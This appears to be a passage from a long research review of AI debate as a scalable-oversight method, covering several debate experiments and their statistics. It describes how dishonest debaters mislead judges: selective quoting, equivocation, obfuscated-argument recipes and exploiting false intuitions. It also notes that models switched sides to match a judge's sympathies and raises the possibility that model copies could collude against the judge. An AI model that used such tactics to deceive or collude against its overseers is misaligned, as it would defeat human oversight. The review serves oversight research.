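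| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | 17 points |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | 16 points |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | 17 points |

The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy is statistically significant (p = 0.04). The two AI conditions do not differ significantly from each other or from the human conditions. Human debate was also the only condition in which judges averaged better than −1, the score for answering 50% immediately. In the other three conditions, they would have done better on average by giving that answer.

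One question about a spy story shows how an opponent can help the judge. The Russian agent Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cubans, and the judge has to decide whether he wants to use them as scapegoats or have them cause trouble for the Americans. A consultant assigned to the second answer, which is wrong, kept returning to a genuine quotation in which Pashkov tells the Cubans that "we favor any disturbance close to the United States." When the judge asked for evidence for the other answer, the consultant mentioned that the Cubans were later arrested but not that Pashkov had framed them. After many rounds, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, suspecting that the consultant was hiding something. In a debate on the same question, the honest debater quoted the passage where Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge in that debate had leaned toward the wrong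 answer after the first round but ended up 99% confident in the right one.

Consultants quoted more than debaters did, but their judges were less accurate. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes credible without a supporting quotation if a well-informed opponent leaves it unchallenged, and that a consultant's claims, which no opponent checks, never become credible without one.

No judge could be expected to score 100%, because some of the questions are faulty. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the official answer was really correct. They called it disputable 10% of the time and wrong about 3% of the time. Counting disputable answers as half right, Michael and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%. The estimate is rough because debaters can also argue about what the question writer had in mind. In a debate about a story called *Rx*, one debater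 pointed out that neither answer was right, then argued for the one the writer probably believed. The judge called the round deeply confusing and guessed, and the guess was scored as correct.

Judges were also overconfident when they were most certain. When they were at least 95% confident in a human debate, they were right 88% of the time, so an overseer who acted only on these verdicts would have been wrong about one time in eight. Faulty questions may account for some of these errors.

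The GPT-4 sessions are better evidence about GPT-4 than about AI debaters in general. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was material it had already used. As a consultant, it was so bad at lying that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time. Current models are far more capable, and the experiments with other model debaters on the same dataset are better evidence about them.

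Differences in timing and practice complicate the table's comparison between conditions. Michael and colleagues collected debates from February to August 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June and AI debaters in July, and participants came and went during the study. By the summer, the regulars had much more practice at debate than at consultancy, which may have made consultancy look worse. After adjusting for which judges took part in which condition, the difference is barely significant (p = 0.049). Valentine, who worked on later debate experiments, reported that he and his colleagues had given the human transcripts to a GPT-4 judge, which also did better on debates than on consultancies. That makes the human judges' lack of practice a less likely explanation, although the transcripts still include any unskilful questions those judges asked.

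### Why the studies disagree

Michael and colleagues think several features of their experiment might explain why debate helped. Their judges could not open the story, so they had to rely on the debaters. In the earlier studies, a sceptical judge could ignore the arguments and search the text, and some did. Judges in the NYU debates could also ask questions, and the debates had no fixed length, so a debater who lied in any round had to expect his opponent to get a chance to answer.

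There is a little evidence about each of these. In pilot debates without questions from the judge, Michael and colleagues found that judges' basic confusions sometimes went uncorrected and that honest debaters stopped too early because they overestimated how clear they had been. This supports letting the judge speak, but they did not measure how much it improves accuracy. The human debates averaged only 2.7 rounds, not much longer than the two turns that had failed to help before. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges of model debaters were equally accurate after one turn and after two. The number of rounds may therefore matter little. But both formats had a fixed length, so the comparison does not test whether debaters lie less when they know the debate can always go on.

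The experiments also differed in ways unrelated to the rules. Parrish and colleagues recruited online workers and freelancers who never met. Michael and colleagues recruited competitive debaters, gave them feedback after every session, and held regular meetings about what had gone wrong. They also filtered the questions more strictly. Because all of these changed at once, nobody can say which of them caused the difference in results, or whether any one alone would have been enough.

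The studies may not contradict each other, because they asked different questions. Parrish and colleagues found that arguments don't help a judge who already has the relevant excerpts. Michael and colleagues found that two opposed experts help a judge more than one unreliable expert does, but they never showed judges the quotations from both sides without the arguments. The benefit of debate in their experiment may come mostly from having an opponent who picks out the passages that a liar would leave out, with the arguing itself adding little.

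A proper test would vary each feature separately: whether the story is hidden, whether the debate's length is fixed, whether the judge can talk, and whether quotations come with arguments. That would take a lot of work, because researchers need roughly 250 sessions in each group they compare to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 84% versus 74%. Michael and colleagues took almost a year to get from their first pilots to 413 sessions across four conditions.

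### What went wrong in the wrong verdicts

Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, often more than one per session. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates, so about 24 verdicts were wrong. In 46% of these, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 29%, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge held. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

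They expect the first of these causes to fade as debaters get better. If it did, and nothing else changed, up to 11 of the 24 wrong verdicts would become right, raising accuracy to about 92%, roughly as high as the faulty questions allow.

However, the dishonest debaters would improve too. Judges reached the right verdict in about 130 debates, and the gain would disappear if better liars won 11 of those, or one in twelve. Michael and colleagues recognise that honest and dishonest debaters would improve together and say that more evidence is needed. Their own data can't show which effect is larger. Accuracy was 78% with GPT-4 debaters and 84% with human debaters, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

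The error analysis can also miss dishonest debaters' mistakes. A researcher with the story in front of her can find a decisive passage that an honest debater overlooked, but the transcript contains no trace of a winning lie that a dishonest debater never thought of. To notice the omission, she would have to invent the lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the opponent would have found an answer. Michael and colleagues write that there may be strong dishonest strategies that their debaters didn't discover or gave up on too easily, and that finding them may require AI debaters under much heavier pressure to win. Counting only the honest debaters' mistakes makes it look as though more skill would mainly help honest debaters.

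The causes of the judges' mistakes suggest that an opponent helped mostly by bringing out missing evidence, and did little about the judges' own errors. In about 13 of the 96 human consultancies (14%), the judge went wrong because she could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The closest equivalent in debates, an honest debater failing to present important evidence, contributed to a wrong verdict in about 7%. False intuitions misled the judge in about 6% of consultancies and 5% of debates, and inattention played a part in 5% and 6%. The numbers are small and the labels overlap, but the pattern would fit Kenton and colleagues' later finding that debate reliably beat direct answering only when the debaters had information the judge lacked.

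Some of the judges' errors look easy to prevent. In a debate about a story called *The Avenger*, the judge read one statement from each side, assumed that nothing more would follow, and gave the wrong answer a 70% probability. Requiring at least one more round after the opening statements, or after the judge changes her mind, would prevent this. It would prevent fewer of the errors caused by false intuitions. More skilful liars would presumably be better at finding intuitions to exploit, so these errors could become more common as debaters improve, even as errors from poor use of evidence become less common.

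Debaters assigned the correct answer did not always tell the truth, either. Under the 2018 proposal, the judge would rule against anyone caught in a lie, but Michael and colleagues left this to the judges, since even truthful debaters misread things. Judges came to punish obvious lies anyway. In about two of the 24 wrong verdicts, the debater with the correct answer had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. In at least one debate, the honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

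### How much 154 debates can show

The 95% margin of error for 84% accuracy in 154 debates is 1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 / 154), or about 6 percentage points, so true accuracy under the same conditions could be from 78% to 90%. The 95% range for the difference in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy is wider, from almost nothing to about 20 points. These calculations assume that the debates are independent, which is not quite true because Michael and colleagues held about three debates per story and sometimes repeated a question. They checked whether verdicts on the same story or question tended to agree and found little sign of it.

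Even if judges had been right in all 154 debates, that record would have been compatible with one failure in every 50 or so debates. If judges fail in a fraction f of debates, the chance of seeing no failure in 154 is (1 − f)^154, which stays above 5% until f reaches about 1.9%. The two best judges in the experiment did get every verdict right, in 36 debates between them. By the same calculation, their record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 8%, and even that limit is too low, because Michael and colleagues singled out these two judges after seeing the results.

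A failure rate of 2% would be far too high where a single wrong verdict could cause a disaster. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.1%, experimenters would need about 3,000 debates in a row without a mistake. They could not get such a run using QuALITY, however many debates they ran, because even a perfect judge would disagree with the answer key on several percent of the questions.

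More debates would not make up for the small number of debaters either. The margin of error covers only chance variation among sessions like those in the experiment. The same nineteen people wrote and judged all of those sessions, and a thousand more debates between them would reveal little about a liar with a trick none of them had thought of.

### Which disputes a quotation can settle

Verified quotations greatly limit a liar in these debates. He can't invent dialogue, so he has to choose real lines selectively or misinterpret them, as the consultant did with Pashkov, and an honest opponent who has read the same story knows what he left out. Quotations can also help with claims that something is *not* in the story. One writer for Parrish and colleagues argued that a story about an alien ship never mentions bounty hunters. Although no excerpt can prove this, the opponent could refute it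 with a single one, so the judge has good reason to believe the claim if the opponent doesn't.

This means that judges in a debate need to read very little of the text. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, or about 1,000 characters out of nearly 28,000. Judges got the rest of the plot from the debaters' summaries, which they could trust to some extent because the other side would have objected to a false one. If this carried over to larger bodies of text, a judge could settle a dispute about a million pages after reading a few paragraphs.

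For some real questions, as in the experiment, an authoritative record exists, both sides can search all of it, and the judge can understand the passage that decides the matter. Two lawyers may disagree about whether a contract allows a tenant to sublet, or two auditors about whether a manager's emails show that she knew of a loss before she reported it. A company might want to know whether its AI agent read a confidential file last Tuesday, when it has a complete and reliable log of what the agent did. Even in these cases, the experiment assumes more openness than people often get. Michael and colleagues note that in American litigation, each side can keep much of its evidence secret before the trial.

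For other questions, there is no text that contains the answer. A quotation from a medical journal proves only that somebody wrote the sentence, so the drug may still not work. If Nora is judging the proof that no mathematician can follow, a debater can prove to her that line 4,012 is genuine, but she still won't know whether it follows from line 4,011. A forecast has no record to quote from yet. If the question is whether a hiring system treats women unfairly across 100,000 applications, both debaters can find dozens of genuine cases for their side, but the answer depends on how common each kind of case is.

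Michael and colleagues raise a related worry about knowledge that comes from many examples, such as a native speaker's sense of what sounds right or an experienced doctor's hunch. A system might have such knowledge but be unable to support it with a few facts. They propose extending the idea of a verified quotation to other subjects. Debaters could run disputed code in front of the judge, link to web pages, or propose an experiment for her to carry out on an open scientific question. Running code is about as conclusive as quoting a story, but a web page is less conclusive because the judge has to decide whether to believe it.

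Debating about stories may also have helped prevent obfuscated arguments, which had been a serious problem in earlier debates about physics. Michael and colleagues saw few of them. They mention several differences from the physics debates, including that their debaters could ground their arguments in evidence. Even a long and confusing argument about a story eventually makes a claim about what happened, which the opponent can check against the text, whereas an argument about physics may contain no step that anyone can look up.

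Finally, the debaters in these experiments have an advantage over the judges only because the judges haven't read the story, which would take them half an hour. In the slides for a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman, a co-author of all three experiments, called for a harder benchmark, on which smart, careful judges with plenty of resources would still have to rely on the debaters. He also asked what happens if the simplest argument for an answer is too complex for any judge. These experiments can't test that, because ordinary readers can understand a 6,000-word story.

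## How judge accuracy changes with the debaters' skill and willingness to deceive

Michael and colleagues could not tell from their data whether better debaters would lead to better or worse verdicts. Experiments can't include superhuman debaters, but researchers can compare weak debaters with stronger ones to see whether the judge's accuracy rises or falls. If it rises at every level of skill they can test, that is some reason to expect good verdicts beyond that range. The strength of that reason depends on why accuracy rises and whether the same cause would still operate with much stronger debaters.

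### Verdicts improved as debaters became more persuasive

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) measured such a trend in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had language models debate hard QuALITY questions for three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech. As in the NYU debates, the judges could not see the story, and software marked genuine quotations.

The researchers created 20 debaters of different strengths from different combinations of four models of the time and two methods of improving their speeches. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N versions of a speech, and a second model without access to the story picks the one it rates most persuasive. In critique-and-refinement, another model writes several critiques of a speech, and the debater revises the speech using the most helpful one.

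Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness without using the answer key. They held a tournament in which the debaters argued both answers to each question, then used the verdicts to calculate an Elo rating for each debater, as in chess. A debater rated E₁ should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)) of its debates against one rated E₂, or about 76% with a 200-point lead. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, and the researchers checked how often the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, picked the correct answer.

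The judge was more accurate when the debater had a higher rating. Models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the stronger debaters. The trend also appeared with two other model judges. With a single consultant, however, the judge was less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive. This contrast is the best evidence in the experiment that having an opponent matters, because the researchers optimised consultants and debaters for persuasiveness with the same methods.

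With GPT-4-Turbo debaters and consultants, and the best of 16 versions of each speech, judges reached the following accuracy:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between judging without the story and judging with it. The 21 human judges made 953 judgements but on only 47 questions, and their score without help comes from a separate set of 24. Letting the human judges question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy in debates, which counts against the idea that debate worked at NYU because the judge could ask questions.

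The evidence for this trend comes mainly from model judges. Khan and colleagues tested only two weaker debaters with human judges, one based on Claude 2.1 and the other on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Human judges were less accurate with both than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, which fits the trend. But the human judges' results with the two weaker debaters were very similar, although model judges had rated them 139 points apart. Different things evidently persuade models and people, so a rating from model judges may not predict how human accuracy will change.

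Better quoting probably explains part of the rise in judge accuracy. Weaker debaters more often invented quotations or repeated old ones, while stronger debaters quoted longer, genuine passages. Accurate quoting should help the honest debater more, since the story usually contains better evidence for the true answer. When the researchers removed the quotation tool, judge accuracy fell.

In an online discussion, one critic said the claim in Khan and colleagues' abstract that debate "consistently helps" models and people answer questions was too broad. The experiment covered a single dataset, on which the judge's only disadvantage was not having the text, and the critic understood that debate had failed to help in several other settings. The critic thought the paper had found one case in which debate works well. Valentine, replying for the group, agreed to add caveats, and one version of the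 abstract does restrict the claim to QuALITY. He said they had first tried debates without hidden information, without success, but only for a few weeks and without training any debaters, so he did not think this was strong evidence against debate. He also acknowledged that they had tested the link between persuasiveness and accuracy only on QuALITY and hoped that others would try to replicate it elsewhere.

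### A flat trend with general ability

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured a debater's strength by general ability rather than persuasiveness. They took general ability from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of model answers. They tested every combination of debater and judge among 13 models, then gave each model separate Elo ratings as a judge and as a debater. A debater's rating rises when judges pick the wrong answer.

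On three of the four datasets Engels and colleagues used, including QuALITY, more capable models were better judges, but the debaters' capability did not affect the judge's accuracy. On the fourth, capability made little difference in either role. They find this promising because it suggests that a good judge may remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters. However, they used only 20 questions from each dataset, so a different sample might have shown that the debaters' capability does matter.

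Their result is compatible with the rising trend that Khan and colleagues found. A model can be more capable in general without being better at persuading a particular judge, and best-of-N sampling selects speeches for how well they persuade that judge. Still, the two results together give less support than the QuALITY tournament alone for the hope that verdicts improve as AI improves.

Engels and colleagues also estimated how well debate would work across a gap of 400 points in general ability, at which people voting in Chatbot Arena should prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The estimate is for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. For example,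 four steps that each succeed 85% of the time would all succeed about 52% of the time.

Debate's chance of success was 51.7% at a gap of 400 points, using the number of steps that gave the highest chance for that gap. Even with the best number of steps for each gap, the chance falls towards 50% as the gap grows, which a judge could get in a single debate by tossing a coin.

This figure is extrapolated from the data rather than measured, because the strongest and weakest models in the experiment differed by only 274 points, not 400. The estimate assumes that the trends continue in straight lines and that the steps in the chain are independent. Still, it illustrates a limit of the encouraging result about debaters. If stronger debaters make no difference to a judge's accuracy, they also do not help a judge who is close to guessing.

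### When one debater is better than the other

The results so far concern the gap between the debaters and the judge. Both groups measured judge accuracy with the same model on both sides of the debate, so they did not test how accuracy changes when one debater is more skilled than the other.

The Elo formula shows why debate needs equal opponents. If defending the correct answer is worth 200 points, a judge hearing two equally persuasive debaters is right 76% of the time. If the dishonest debater is 200 points more persuasive than the honest one, the two advantages cancel out and the judge is right only half the time. If the gap is 400 points, the judge is right 24% of the time. The best GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo debaters that Khan and colleagues tested with human judges were 201 points apart, so a 200-point mismatch can occur between models available in the same year.

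A skill gap between debaters would reduce accuracy even if the stronger one were honest half the time. With a 200-point gap, the judge would be right about 91% of the time when the stronger debater was honest and 50% when the weaker one was. The average is about 70%, compared with 76% for equally skilled debaters. An adversary would presumably try to make the stronger debater the dishonest one.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) observed how unequal skill affected debates on questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of the time against three weaker models. Every model argued both sides of each question, so the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was evidently responding to something besides which answer a debater defended. But skill often made no difference. When both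 debaters spoke at the same time, about 85% of the judgements on a typical question favoured the same answer, whichever debater defended it.

Debate rules can also give one of two otherwise equal debaters an advantage. When the models took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings, usually by a wide margin. Kovařík and Carey recommended checking for this advantage. Simultaneous speeches remove it because neither debater can answer the other's final speech.

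### Debaters that are reluctant to lie

Two copies of the same model are equal debaters only if the model argues equally hard for either answer. Companies train chat models to be honest, which may handicap whichever copy has to defend the wrong answer. In the earlier NYU sessions, GPT-4 was strikingly bad at lying when it served as a consultant. Khan and colleagues noticed that their debaters often conceded when defending the wrong answer. They reduced the problem by choosing the most plausible wrong answer to each question and revising the instructions, but they caution that debate may not be suitable for deceptive models.

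Honesty training can make a test too easy because it can make a debater reluctant to argue for the false answer, which adds to the advantage the honest side gets from having the truth. In the example above, if half of the honest side's 200-point advantage came from this reluctance, a fully willing liar would reduce the judge's accuracy from 76% to 64% with the same rules, questions and judge. A high score therefore cannot show how much of the honest side's advantage would remain against a model fully willing to lie.

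The results for consultants suggest that the handicap is real. Khan and colleagues think honesty training made their models bad at defending wrong answers, and that selecting the most persuasive speeches gave the models a chance to find more deceptive approaches. This would explain why judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Dishonest debaters went through the same selection, yet judges became more accurate, so having an opponent apparently more than offset the improvement in lying. This is encouraging, but the models' lying may have improved only slightly compared with what training a model to deceive could achieve.

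Carro and colleagues argue that a debater who defends a false answer is lying only if it thinks the answer is false. To find out what four models believed, they asked them 300 questions five times each, then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer. They then compared how persuasive each model was when it argued for its own answer and when it argued against it.

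All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues say this supports the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But when GPT-5-chat compared single arguments by the same model, without knowing which side the model believed, it rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, though they doubt that this explanation from human psychology applies to models.

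The judge's prior beliefs may be a simpler explanation. The judge strongly tended to pick the same answer to a question whoever defended it, which Carro and colleagues attribute largely to those beliefs. If the judge's beliefs often matched the debaters', a model arguing for its own view had an easier side to defend and would win more often even if its arguments were worse. The questions have no answer key, so the experiment can't show whether the verdicts were more accurate when debaters argued for what they believed. It also had no human judges.

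The experiment does show that a model's beliefs do not prevent it from arguing for the side likely to win. Carro and colleagues described a judge who disagreed with the model, then let the model choose a side. For example, a model that put duty before retribution was told that the judge was vengeful. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely argued against their own view when they had no description of the judge. Honest behavior under neutral conditions may therefore be a poor guide to what a debater will do once it knows the judge's sympathies.

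People may be more willing than these models to exploit a judge's assumptions. In the NYU debates between people, false intuitions contributed to 29% of wrong verdicts, compared with 5% in the model debates that Khan and colleagues analysed. This comparison is rough because the numbers are small and two research teams applied the labels separately.

### Are the human debaters of 2023 still a strong adversary?

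In 2023, people were better at lying than models were, so a university debate team was a reasonable choice of adversary. Models have since overtaken much stronger human debaters at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing, and were paid more the more persuasive they were. They and several AI models then tried to change people's views on British policy in text conversations of about 14 minutes.

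The debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI still moved agreement 4.1 points more than they did. Across both experiments, no individual debater or layperson had an estimated effect above the AI average.

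The models' advantage seems to come from the amount they can write. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the models averaged 294 words and replied almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims dropped from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. People's sense that their partner had lied barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were false (0.05).

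Debate experiments already limit the length of speeches. Coached debaters tied with a slowed-down AI, which suggests that under such limits, skilled people can still stand in for an AI that argues in ordinary ways. They are a weak stand-in for an AI that can write as much as it likes, because a liar who makes 37 claims in one debate could leave the honest side no room to refute them all. This is a faster version of the stalling that Kovařík and Carey described.

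Even the tie is little evidence of how well a determined liar would do. Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to persuade people by giving them information, but didn't train them to exploit a judge or give them an answer key to argue against. The conversations also had no opponent, so they resemble consultancy more than debate, and the study measured changes in opinion instead of right or wrong verdicts. It can't show that judges would be less accurate in a debate between today's models. But its results make it hard to treat the NYU students' failure to find a winning lie as evidence that a much better persuader would fail too.

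### How a rising trend could reverse

Judge accuracy can rise with the debaters' skill even though skill also makes the dishonest debater better at deceiving the judge. Suppose the judge gives a wrong verdict only when the honest debater overlooks the decisive passage or the dishonest debater finds a lie the judge will believe, and that these never happen in the same debate. At the lowest level of skill, the honest debater overlooks the passage in 20% of debates and the dishonest debater finds a believable lie in 2%, so the judge is right 78% of the time. At the second level, these figures are 10% and 4%, and accuracy rises to 86%. At the third, they are 5% and 8%, and accuracy reaches 87%. At the fourth, they are 2% and 16%, and accuracy falls to 82%. Researchers who could test only the first three levels would report that more skill leads to better verdicts.

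The errors that Khan and colleagues found are compatible with such a curve. The honest debater chose poor quotations or used them badly in 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly. Khan and colleagues conclude that better debaters could raise accuracy further, which is plausible. But this improvement would stop once honest debaters reliably presented the best evidence in the story, while there is no equally obvious limit on how good debaters can become at lying.

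Best-of-N sampling is also a weak test of the judge, because it can only select from speeches that the model already writes. If the model writes a misleading speech that would fool the judge only once in a million attempts, the chance that 16 versions will include it is about 16 in a million. A model that learns from its wins could learn to write it every time. GPT-4-Turbo stopped becoming more persuasive beyond 16 versions, although the researchers had also changed the setting that controls how varied its speeches were.

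The trend also depends on which speeches the selecting model rates highly. In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo both picked the speeches and judged the debates. When GPT-4-Base picked the speeches instead, the link between skill and accuracy was weaker. If a judge tends to rate true arguments higher, selecting speeches for its approval will tend to select true ones. On questions where the judge makes systematic errors, the same selection would favour speeches that appeal to those errors.

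Valentine expected that people who knew a language model was judging their debate would try strange strategies that ordinary debaters don't use. He would not have been surprised if these worked well enough to break the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. He didn't think this would be strong evidence against debate, because he considered current models much easier to fool in this way than people. He may be right, but then the most consistent evidence for the link comes from language model judges, the ones more easily fooled.

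A harder test would keep the honest debater the same and improve only the dishonest one. Judge accuracy would probably fall, and how quickly it fell would show how much the honest debater's advantage depends on a weak opponent. Researchers could then improve the honest debater and see whether accuracy recovers. Improving both debaters together shows only the net effect on accuracy, which can rise even as the dishonest debater gets better at misleading the judge.

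Even this test would assume that the debaters compete. Engels and colleagues note that advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, but they leave that possibility out of their analysis. If two copies of a model both preferred the same wrong verdict, the copy assigned to argue for the correct answer could omit the decisive passage. The deception would then be harder to notice if both copies were more skilful.

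## Human judges who lack expertise rather than the text

The judges in the story debates lacked only the text, but Nora could have every page of the proof that no mathematician can follow and still not know whether it is sound. The overseers of a superhuman system will often be in that position, so using judges who lack expertise is closer to the intended case than hiding a text from them. Such judges also lose the verified quotations that did much to restrain liars in the story debates. Michael and colleagues say it is unclear how their result would apply to larger gaps in knowledge or to gaps in reasoning skill.

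### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they held at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One puzzle is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team had also tried debates about a hidden text, but preferred physics because it requires debaters to use concepts that confuse the judge. They looked for puzzles that attentive laypeople often get wrong, that the debaters could answer reliably, and that no single argument would settle.

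Researchers and hired contractors did the debating. The researchers wanted rules under which judges with ten minutes per debate would be right more than 90% of the time and lying would plainly be a disadvantage. Whenever a dishonest debater found a tactic that worked, they changed the rules and tried again. They weren't trying to estimate judges' average accuracy, and their write-ups don't report it, so this work can't show how often debate succeeds. It is more informative about how debate fails, because the debaters assigned to lie were looking for weaknesses in the rules.

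At first the debaters exchanged free text, and the team planned to have online workers judge the transcripts but worried that they would be careless. Smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate were not reliable either, because the dishonest debaters were too hard to pin down. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater avoided answering by pretending not to understand and asking a different question.

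Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), list the tactics that the team met and the rules they introduced in response, including these:

| Dishonest tactic | Rule change |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering away from weak points | Each round narrows the debate to one disputed claim, and the last round decides the winner |
| Using a term in two senses | Cross-examination of an earlier copy of the debater |
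| Making true claims that mislead when put together | Debaters may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | A debater pays part of their score to choose the next claim |
| Slightly overstating a probability | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

Ambiguity was especially hard to handle. One debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would cause a spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The liar could switch meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked, and the honest debater had very little space to explain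 the trick to a layperson. Cross-examination forces the liar to commit to one meaning. Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the team suggested bringing in a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate.

They also screened later judges, who had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This is a good way to create an expertise gap without recruiting people who reason badly.

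### A flaw that neither debater can find

One tactic still worked after all the rule changes. It came up when Beth Barnes argued both sides of a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, ignoring friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault. Under the rules at the time, the judge accepted an argument if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

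Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument and give a recipe for building one in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a statement F that both debaters know to be false. She picks another statement, A, which as far as either of them can tell is equally likely to be true or false. She then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these claims imply F, which is false, so at least one of them must be false. If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. Bob knows that exactly one of the claims is wrong, but he has to guess which.

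Alice can defend each claim in the same way. To support A, she picks another uncertain statement, B, and claims both that B implies A and that if B implies A, then A is true. In logic, "B implies A" is false only when B is true and A is false. So if A is true, both new claims are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. She splits her second original claim in the same way, using another uncertain statement, C. One of the four resulting claims is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and Bob's guesses lead to the false one in about one debate out of 1,024. In all the others, Nora examines a true claim, finds it true, and awards the debate to Alice.

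Nora judged all of these debates flawlessly. Bob lost because he lacked the unlimited computing power that debaters have in the early theorems.

The judge can't reject every argument that Bob says contains an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob would then say the same about sound arguments. Sound arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano drew up honest arguments for two of their physics answers and had about 30 claims in each before they were halfway through. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of it. Even that may not be enough, because if an argument has 60 claims and each is independently 99% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only about 55%.

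Barnes and Christiano believed they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and they found no feature that reliably distinguished these arguments from honest ones. A judge might notice a suspicious structure only in simple cases. An experienced physicist may sense, from having solved many problems, that one way of setting up a problem will get messy and another will stay clean, but may be unable to justify this to a layperson step by step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be able to verify only arguments that are short enough for a debater to find any flaw by searching, or robust enough to survive a few errors. They think many important decisions rest on arguments of neither kind. Prover-estimator debate is a later attempt to solve this problem.

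This evidence is limited because the researchers built the arguments deliberately and, according to a reply to a reader's question, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The debates therefore show that a skilled liar can create such arguments, but not how often the arguments would win. It is also unclear whether more capable debaters would reduce the problem or worsen it. An opponent who knew more physics would spot the mistake about the pipes, but a more skilled liar would look for a claim at the edge of what the opponent knows. If the debaters are two copies of one model, the liar can tell where that edge is because both have the same knowledge.

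### Why the story debates escaped the problem

Obfuscated arguments were rare in the story debates. Only about one of the roughly 24 wrong verdicts came from a debate that even an attentive judge would have found hard to follow. This is probably because Alice's recipe requires a relevant statement whose truth neither debater can determine, and there are few such statements about a short story that both can search.

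The rules also differed. The last narrow claim decided the outcome of the physics debates, whereas the judges at New York University weighed the whole debate and gave a probability. An honest debater there could therefore have won with the perpetual motion argument without finding the mistake in the other argument. This probably helped honest debaters, but it can't be the full explanation, because Barnes and Christiano also saw obfuscation in free-text debates. They could not tell how much obfuscation helped the liar in those debates, since the format offers many other ways to cause confusion.

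Finally, the OpenAI team spent months on a small set of puzzles, looking for lies that would win. The NYU debaters moved from story to story, and their short debates left little room to build a large argument. Nobody has given determined liars several weeks with one story, or tried the NYU rules on physics puzzles, so we can only guess how much each difference contributed.

### Non-programmers judging code

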